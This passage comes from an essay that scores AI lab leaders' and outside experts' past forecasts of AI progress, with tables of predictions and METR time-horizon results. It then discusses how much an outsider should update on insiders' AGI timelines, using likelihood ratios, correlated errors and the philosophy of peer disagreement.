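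A pace that keeps quickening could also do it. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace would take just under three years. That would require AI's help with research to compound, which the labs' disclosures don't establish. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which could be the first step of such a process or a single jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd checked the public signs in 2026 and thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

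A secret held by one lab also couldn't explain early AGI forecasts at its rivals, unless they had all discovered it. Nor could a recent secret have caused the gap, because around 2019 OpenAI's staff expected AGI to arrive about four decades sooner than researchers who published at leading conferences did. If the staff had been relying on a hidden result, it would almost certainly have come out by now, and it should have brought the two groups' forecasts together.

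## Have insiders forecast better than outsiders?

Insiders have tended to predict narrow milestones too early, and outsiders too late. Amodei's best-known forecast, about how much code AI would write, was months too early even for his own company. Many researchers and forecasters outside the labs gave dates that were years too late. But almost none of the lab leaders' dates for AGI have arrived yet, and the main published accuracy scores don't separate lab staff from other experts.

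Insiders' past forecasts are still a better test than arguments about their motives. If insiders predict early dates only because of bias, those dates should keep passing without the predicted result. Forecasts based on good evidence should mostly come true, and the ones that miss should be too late about as often as too early.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can favour optimists. When AI improves faster than anyone had good reason to expect, people who always predict early dates look well informed, just as someone who always predicts rising share prices looks skilled in a boom.

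### What makes a score fair

A forecast needs a date, an outcome that other people can check and a deadline that has passed before anyone can score it. Scorers should also choose the forecasts before looking at the results, because famous forecasts are often the ones that were spectacularly right or badly wrong.

Scores also depend on a forecast's exact wording, because a paraphrase can turn a possibility into a firm prediction. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. In a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), this became a claim that AI would be writing all code within a year.

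Near misses need care as well. If someone forecasts an event by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, a simple deadline check counts that as a failure, as *Forecasting AI Progress* points out. It is fairer to ask forecasters for a probability by each of several dates, which makes it possible to compare them like this:

*A's lead over B in bits = log₂(probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to it)*

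One forecaster leads another by one bit after giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied this measure to Amodei's forecast. It took his central estimate to be 4.5 months, which implied about a 35% chance that the forecast would not come true within six months. It did not, and the post claimed a lead of a little over one bit for its author, who had predicted this. Someone who had given failure a 75% chance would have led by 1.1 bits. It would take many leads this small to show that one person forecasts better than another.

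### How the leaders' forecasts turned out

These nine forecasts are mostly well known, so they aren't a random sample of what lab leaders have said:

| Forecast | Final deadline | Result so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Musk, December 2024:** AI "increasingly likely" to be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | AI still failed at some ordinary office work in November 2026 | Too early |
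| **Amodei, March 2025:** AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code that autumn | Too early |
| **Amodei, March 2025:** AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" at Anthropic by January, according to an employee | Apparently true of Anthropic, but hedged |
| **Altman, October 2025:** an AI research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | No agreed test | No score |
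| **Amodei, January 2026:** AI may handle most of software engineers' work | January 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| **Anthropic, March 2025:** AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Strong in mathematics, weaker in office work | Not yet due |
| **Musk, January 2026:** AI smarter than any single human | End of 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| **Altman, January 2025:** AGI, probably | January 2029 | Open | Not yet due |
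| **Hassabis, March 2025:** AGI in five to ten years | March 2035 | Open | Not yet due |

The forecast about 90% of code is the easiest to check. When the six months ended, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that it hadn't come true across the industry. Redwood Research set an easier test by counting only Anthropic's code. About seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't fully check it.

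Amodei judged his own forecast more generously. He told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Counting scripts that staff ran once and threw away would have brought the share closer to 90%, but few listeners would have taken his forecast to include them.

Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". Cherny created Claude Code, the tool that wrote much of that code. Redwood Research had rejected another employee's earlier claim of 90%. If Cherny was right, Anthropic passed 90% less than five months after Amodei's deadline. Amodei was right that the change was near but got the date wrong, even though he could see unreleased models and his own company's code.

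He also had some control over the outcome. A company can raise the share of its code that AI writes by asking its engineers to use AI for everything, and Anthropic's staff use Claude so much partly to test it. Insiders' forecasts about their own companies are therefore partly plans, and when they come true, they are weaker evidence of foresight than the same forecasts from an outsider would be.

Musk's first forecast failed, but he had said only that success was "increasingly likely", so one failure doesn't prove that he was wrong to say it. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

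The same result counts against Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI, which still has a few months to run. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, counts in the forecast's favor. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The forecast covered most fields, however, so AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but falls short of an ordinary research employee meets only part of it. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that if powerful AI didn't arrive on time, Anthropic would admit its mistake late or not at all.

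Forecasts by lab leaders that proved too cautious are much harder to find than ones that proved too optimistic. Leaders may really tend to predict progress too early, or staff who expected slower progress may have had little reason to publish a date.

### How outsiders' forecasts turned out

Outsiders' errors have mostly been in the other direction:

| Who | Forecast | Result so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
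| **AI researchers, 2022** | AI writes simple Python code around 2027 | ChatGPT could by the end of 2022 | Over four years too late |
| **Tournament forecasters, 2022** | AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 8.6% (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Gold-level performance in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| **LEAP experts, 2025** | 60% chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Right, but probably too late |
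| **LEAP experts, spring 2026** | AI reliably completes 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Not yet due; probably far too low |
| **AI Futures Project, August 2026** | Under 4% chance that AI is speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold in November | About 1.7-fold, by its reading of METR's estimate | Too cautious, if METR is right |

The Python forecast is the clearest miss, although the survey covered researchers who publish at leading conferences, some of whom work at labs. LEAP's 60% was not a mistake in itself, since the Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but if the yearly chance were constant, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 8% by November 2026. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave 81% or more by 2040, which on the same assumption means at least 14% by November 2026. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put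 even less of the probability in the first two years.

METR's time horizon allows a closer comparison. METR tests an AI agent on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as task length, the time human experts need, increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 80% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

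When LEAP opened its spring survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. This figure came less than three weeks after the survey opened and accounted for most of the growth the experts had expected by the end of the year.

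Insiders should do especially well on a question like this, because Anthropic's staff were using Mythos before METR published its figure. But the published median doesn't show lab staff's answers separately.

The forecasts look even lower against later estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses scores on other benchmarks to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by 1 September, nearly eight times what LEAP's experts expected by the end of December. That figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential growth continued for some abilities, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows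 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The hour figures are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even an error that large wouldn't reduce 26.7 hours to 3.4.

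Even METR's own staff have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she added some time because progress might have sped up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), more than double the previous record. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

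A forecast about AI that answers without writing out its reasoning went out of date even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that by 2028 such AI could handle problems that take people seven minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that this model can probably handle problems that take people 15 to 40 minutes.

Some outsiders have expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible. By then, he found, progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. He had good arguments for expecting a leap, but it came later than he had thought it might.

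Forecasters known for early dates can also be too cautious. Kokotajlo's model was the most aggressive at his nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and in August 2026 it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's study of Anthropic. They moved their dates sharply earlier, and all now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. But METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up, including causes other than AI, was only 1.3-fold, in which case the earlier forecasts hadn't been too cautious.

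### Accuracy scores by group

The best published scores come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. On the measure used for Amodei's forecast, the experts scored better by about 1.5 bits per question.

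That apparent advantage for people close to the technology comes from four questions that all depended on how fast the same kind of AI improved, so the superforecasters may have made the same mistake on each. Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

On the climate questions, specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there it made them less accurate. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. If lab staff also tend to expect more of their own technology than generalists do, their recent forecasts may have been accurate partly because AI happened to advance quickly.

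Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Such a formula would have done worse on METR's time horizon in 2026, because the pace had changed.

None of these scores is specific to lab staff. In its one AGI question with a 2030 deadline, the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will give one of the first chances to score outsiders' forecasts of AGI itself.

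### Why success on narrow milestones may not carry over to AGI

A forecaster who is right about progress in coding can still be wrong about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views about risks to humanity by 2100. This gives little support to the idea that whoever best forecast the last benchmark will also be right about 2035, though it doesn't prove that short-run accuracy is uninformative about AGI dates.

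AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then reward a model automatically for getting it right. It has improved more slowly at work that depends on judgement. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported.

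METR's older tasks have a similar limitation. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who attempted them had about as much background knowledge as a new hire. Agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when a person judges their work as a whole.

Naam thinks this undermines the most influential forecasts. He compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. His ratios imply that by September, AI at OpenAI could complete real research tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks would take a person up to about 12 minutes. The equivalent for Google is about 9 minutes. By this measure, the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too optimistic, though it was too cautious when judged by METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

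The comparison may be too harsh, because some real tasks are impossible or badly specified. If 15% of the tasks couldn't be completed for these reasons, AI would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

Even when AI clearly reaches a milestone, it may matter less than expected. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that nobody much needs. A reader disagreed, saying that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising unless code quality had fallen.

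Researchers' forecasts for AI milestones can be only loosely connected to their forecasts for AGI. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2059. Three years later, another group said 2034. The date for human-level AI barely changed between the two surveys, from 2058 to 2060, although they defined it slightly differently. Researchers may have thought that writing a bestseller had little to do with general intelligence. But many probably hadn't thought their AGI dates through, since the expected wait was 57% shorter when they were asked for the year by which AGI had a given chance of arriving, rather than the chance that it would arrive by a given year.

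Cotra suggests that narrow success might carry over further than expected because long software projects can be divided. Teams routinely split a year-long project into shorter jobs, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. Once AI can reliably do two weeks of work, some agents could manage a project while others did the pieces. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large range of software.

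Self-driving cars are the usual historical example of insiders expecting a technology too soon. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none in 2020. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but at the end of 2024 they provided only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median LEAP expert expected 20% by the end of 2030. The people building these cars correctly predicted that the technology would work, but they were wrong by years about when. A car has to handle rare situations safely the first time, whereas a coding agent can run a test, fail and try again. The parallel with AGI is therefore closest for jobs in which a single mistake can be disastrous, and the definition of AGI includes many such jobs.

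## How far should an insider's date move someone outside?

When an insider says that AGI will arrive soon, a listener should ask how likely the insider would be to say so even if it weren't true. Someone who would say "soon" either way may still be right, but their saying it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

### One insider's word

A likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should count. It is the probability of hearing the statement if a claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. A listener can use it to update her own probability once she has turned that probability into odds:

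*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The numbers here are illustrative. A listener gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, so her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. She thinks insiders would say "soon" 90% of the time if AGI is coming by then and 70% of the time if it isn't, partly because sorting by belief can fill a lab with people who already expected AGI soon. Hearing "soon" therefore multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of 90/70, or about 1.29. Her new odds are about 0.32, or a probability of about 24%.

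A more neutral source, who is less likely to say "soon" by default, would move her much further:

| Source | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Her probability after "soon" | Her probability after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| **Neutral source** | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |

She learns more from the insider than from the neutral source only when the insider says "not soon." She had put a 74% probability on an insider saying "soon," so "not soon" is the more surprising answer. This is why statements against a speaker's interest or known leanings deserve extra attention.

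Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the best-known believers in scaling, made a statement a little like this in 2024. As Narayanan and colleagues noted, he told Reuters that the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. But he had already left OpenAI to run a smaller lab, so he had less to lose by saying this than Altman would have had.

Medical research has a similar imbalance. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An unfavourable report from a company is therefore worth noticing. The favourable ones needn't be wrong, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

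Nobody has measured the 70% in the example, and the result depends heavily on it. If insiders would say "soon" only 50% of the time when it was false, hearing it would raise the listener's probability from 20% to 31%, but if they would say it 85% of the time, the probability would rise only to 21%. Past forecasts could help narrow down the figure, but the published accuracy scores don't separate lab staff from other experts.

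She should also check whether her 20% already accounts for lab leaders' forecasts. They have been giving early dates for years, and most people who follow AI have allowed for that. If Altman repeats his forecast, their estimates should barely change, though a revised forecast might change them.

### Why a thousand insiders are not a thousand witnesses

If one insider is weak evidence, a thousand who agree might seem overwhelming. They would be if their errors were independent, because the errors would mostly cancel out. Errors that people share don't cancel, however many people one asks. When *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent people:

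*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

If *r* is 0, everyone counts in full, and if *r* is 1, the whole group counts as one person. At an invented but plausible *r* of 0.3, the 1,334 employees who answered Anthropic's survey would count as about 3.3 independent people. Ten of them would count as 2.7, so the other 1,324 would add very little.

The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how groups solve problems reliably, a thousand-member committee with a correlation of only 0.1 is worth about ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who give probabilities.

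As a rough guide, the listener can raise the likelihood ratio for one insider to the power of the effective number of independent insiders. If all 1,334 employees said "soon", the combined ratio would be 1.29 to the power of 3.3, or about 2.3, which would take her from 20% to about 37%. If she mistakenly treated 20 of them as independent, she would reach 97%.

The correlation depends on how much of people's error is shared:

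*r = (shared error)² ÷ [(shared error)² + (individual error)²]*

Suppose lab staff share an error that is typically four years, and each person also has an individual error that is typically six years. Then *r* is 16/(16 + 36), or about 0.3.

Selection raises *r* because hiring people whose dates were already early can push the whole staff's forecasts in the same direction. If the listener knew that selection had made the dates five years too early, she could correct for it by adding five years. But she doesn't know the size of the shift, and she can't find it out by asking more staff members.

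Culture raises *r* in a different way. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), people who see each other's predictions give more similar ones, which can make the group less accurate. Suppose a few years of lunchtime conversation cut the individual errors from six years to four but left the shared error at four. The correlation would rise to 0.5, and the staff would count as at most two independent forecasters, however many of them there were. Each employee would forecast better after learning from the others, but the staff's average would be no more accurate. Culture would make that average worse if it increased the shared error, for example because everyone adopted a confident founder's mistake.

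Shared evidence raises *r* too. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines experts whose opinions depend on each other for this reason. A hundred engineers who watched the same unreleased model have largely one observation between them, and if the model was misleading, it misled them all. A high correlation therefore means that a listener learns most of what the staff know from the first engineer she asks, but it doesn't prove groupthink.

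She would learn more by asking people at several labs. If the correlation were 0.5 within a lab but 0.2 between labs, any number of people from one lab would count as at most two independent opinions, while large groups from three labs would count as up to 3.3.

Goldman extends the argument to a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. The same is true of a follower who copies the guru only 80% of the time, if he is just as likely to copy him when the guru is mistaken. A second person's agreement counts only if that person would have been more likely to disagree had the claim been false. The two people don't need to have reached the belief entirely independently. If a researcher joined OpenAI doubting that scaling would work, and looked hard for holes in her colleagues' arguments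 without finding any, her agreement adds more weight than that of a researcher who picked up a date from his team.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that agreement can add evidence even when it isn't independent, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Agreement might still count, for example, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If many able researchers choose the same lab after comparing several labs' ideas, their choice is some evidence for that lab's ideas, even if they later defer to its leaders. The evidence is weaker if they mostly compared salaries.

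### Does a belief's cause count against it?

Rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. For example, an engineer's shares in a lab don't make her predicted date for AGI wrong.

Critics can try to avoid this mistake with a debunking argument, which holds that someone would have a belief whether or not it was true, so the fact that they have it is no evidence for it. If the argument succeeds, the listener's likelihood ratio falls to 1, so she stays at 20% and has no reason to go lower. Critics of the labs sometimes miss this and treat a financial motive as evidence that AGI is far away.

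In practice, debunking usually weakens testimony without making it worthless, as with the insider who says "soon" 90% of the time when it is true and 70% when it is false. It also applies only to the engineer's word, not her reasons. If she points to a published trend that the listener can check, her shares don't affect what the trend shows, though they might explain why she mentioned that trend and left out a less encouraging one.

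The engineer herself has a harder problem. She could go through the arguments again to check whether her colleagues have swayed her, but their influence may be the only reason she finds the arguments convincing. An essay at Big Think makes this point about beliefs people get from their upbringing. A professor who learned in graduate school to distrust bold claims has the same problem.

People also find it easier to see bias in others, and often report being less susceptible to it themselves, a tendency that *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) examines. Ballantyne asks how often debunking can rationally protect someone's belief when others disagree. The danger is that almost anyone can debunk the other side. A sceptic can attribute the labs' early dates to shareholdings and echo chambers, and a lab researcher can attribute professors' late dates to fear of ridicule and lack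 of access to the best models.

### Are insiders and outsiders peers?

Philosophers who study disagreement usually start with peers, meaning people who are equally well placed to answer a question. In a standard example by David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen thinks each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely. This follows what Kelly calls the Equal Weight View, that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own.

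If a lab researcher and a professor give each other's views equal weight, they should average their probabilities rather than their predicted dates. If the researcher gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and the professor gives it 10%, both would move to 35%. Averaging predictions of 2029 and 2050 would give them about 2040, a date that both may think unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out the same problem with averaging answers. If one friend calculates that each person owes $43 and the other calculates $45, neither has any reason to think that each owes $44.

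But the researcher and the professor aren't peers by Kelly's (2006) definition, which requires equal intellectual virtues, such as intelligence and honesty, and equal exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. The researcher has seen models and results that the professor hasn't. Peter van Inwagen has argued that private evidence of this kind can justify keeping a belief when a peer disagrees.

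Richard Feldman replies that private evidence usually exists on both sides. He imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking at a college quad. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, yet both should become less sure. A professor who has watched AI tools fail in hospitals may likewise know things that an OpenAI engineer doesn't.

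The Equal Weight View also requires each side's reasons for discounting the other to be independent of the disagreement itself. A professor can't dismiss an insider's judgement because she expects AGI by 2029. He can discount it because she owns shares and works among believers, which would be true whatever date she gave. But she also has independent reasons to discount his, since his colleagues mock bold forecasts and he hasn't used the newest models.

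So each side has a legitimate reason to discount the other, and neither can easily tell whose bias is bigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases to guessing which of two people is heavier. They hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but someone who can't tell who weighs more should decide as if they did. This suggests treating insiders and outsiders as rough peers on whether AGI will arrive by 2040, but giving insiders more weight on what next year's models will do, because their head start matters there.

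Some of these disagreements may be too deep for that to work. People can disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about what it shows. If a lab researcher judges progress by how long a task AI can complete, and an economist thinks only productivity figures matter, each will think the other is relying on the wrong evidence. They would then have trouble recognising each other as peers.

### The case for deferring to insiders

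Young (2025), in *trust the experts*, argues that anyone who wants more true beliefs should usually believe the people who study a subject. Experts know more, so the typical expert has more true opinions about the subject than the typical non-expert. Lab researchers can claim to be the experts on AI progress. They have run experiments that few universities could afford, and outsiders have often expected milestones to arrive years later than they did.

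Many people have thought about AGI only briefly, so Christensen's principle of Minimal Humility adds to the case. Under this principle, someone who has thought casually about a claim for ten minutes should give way to 1,000 people, most of them smarter and better informed, who have thought hard about it and independently reached the opposite conclusion.

But the principle requires the 1,000 to be independent and unanimous, and lab staff are neither. Young's rule doesn't single out the labs either, because professors and forecasters also study AI, and the median expert on the LEAP panel said 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of experts, concludes that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses", and that their forecasts neither establish that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

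The argument for deference is better on narrower questions, such as whether a new training method works. Buck expects employees' information advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition leads companies to release new models quickly. The argument may grow stronger later. If AI sped up one company's research so much that it pulled well ahead, the company could delay its releases, and its staff might then know far more than anyone outside. Outsiders would have more reason to defer to the staff but would hear less from them.

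### The case for judging the arguments directly

Narayanan and colleagues, who think insiders' lead is small, take the opposite view. In a passage that Willison quotes, they call commercial interest a "huge and obvious reason" to give insiders' views less weight. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues more generally against relying on experts. He cites evidence that they have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' are.

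On this view, a listener should ignore the insider's date and ask for the reasons behind it. This has an advantage, because an argument can be good even if the person making it is biased. But if experts share novices' biases, a novice who judges the arguments herself will have the same biases. Some of the arguments also depend on technical questions she can't assess, such as whether a method that works on a small model will work on a large one.

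Goldman suggests some ways around this. A novice can watch two experts debate and notice whether only one of them keeps answering the other's points, although polished speakers can seem better informed than they are. A novice can also check predictions that need no technical knowledge. If a researcher predicts that AI will do a certain job by next June, the novice can see then whether it does, even though she may not understand the reasons for the prediction.

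A listener can judge an insider's arguments and still give some weight to the insider's date. Kelly once argued that a belief stands in for the evidence behind it, so counting both would count the evidence twice. Suppose an engineer predicts AGI in 2029 and her only reason is a public trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. A listener who has already studied that trend should hardly change their estimate. If the engineer says she also has a reason she isn't allowed to share, her date carries some extra information. How much depends on how often people at her lab say the same thing and turn out to be wrong.
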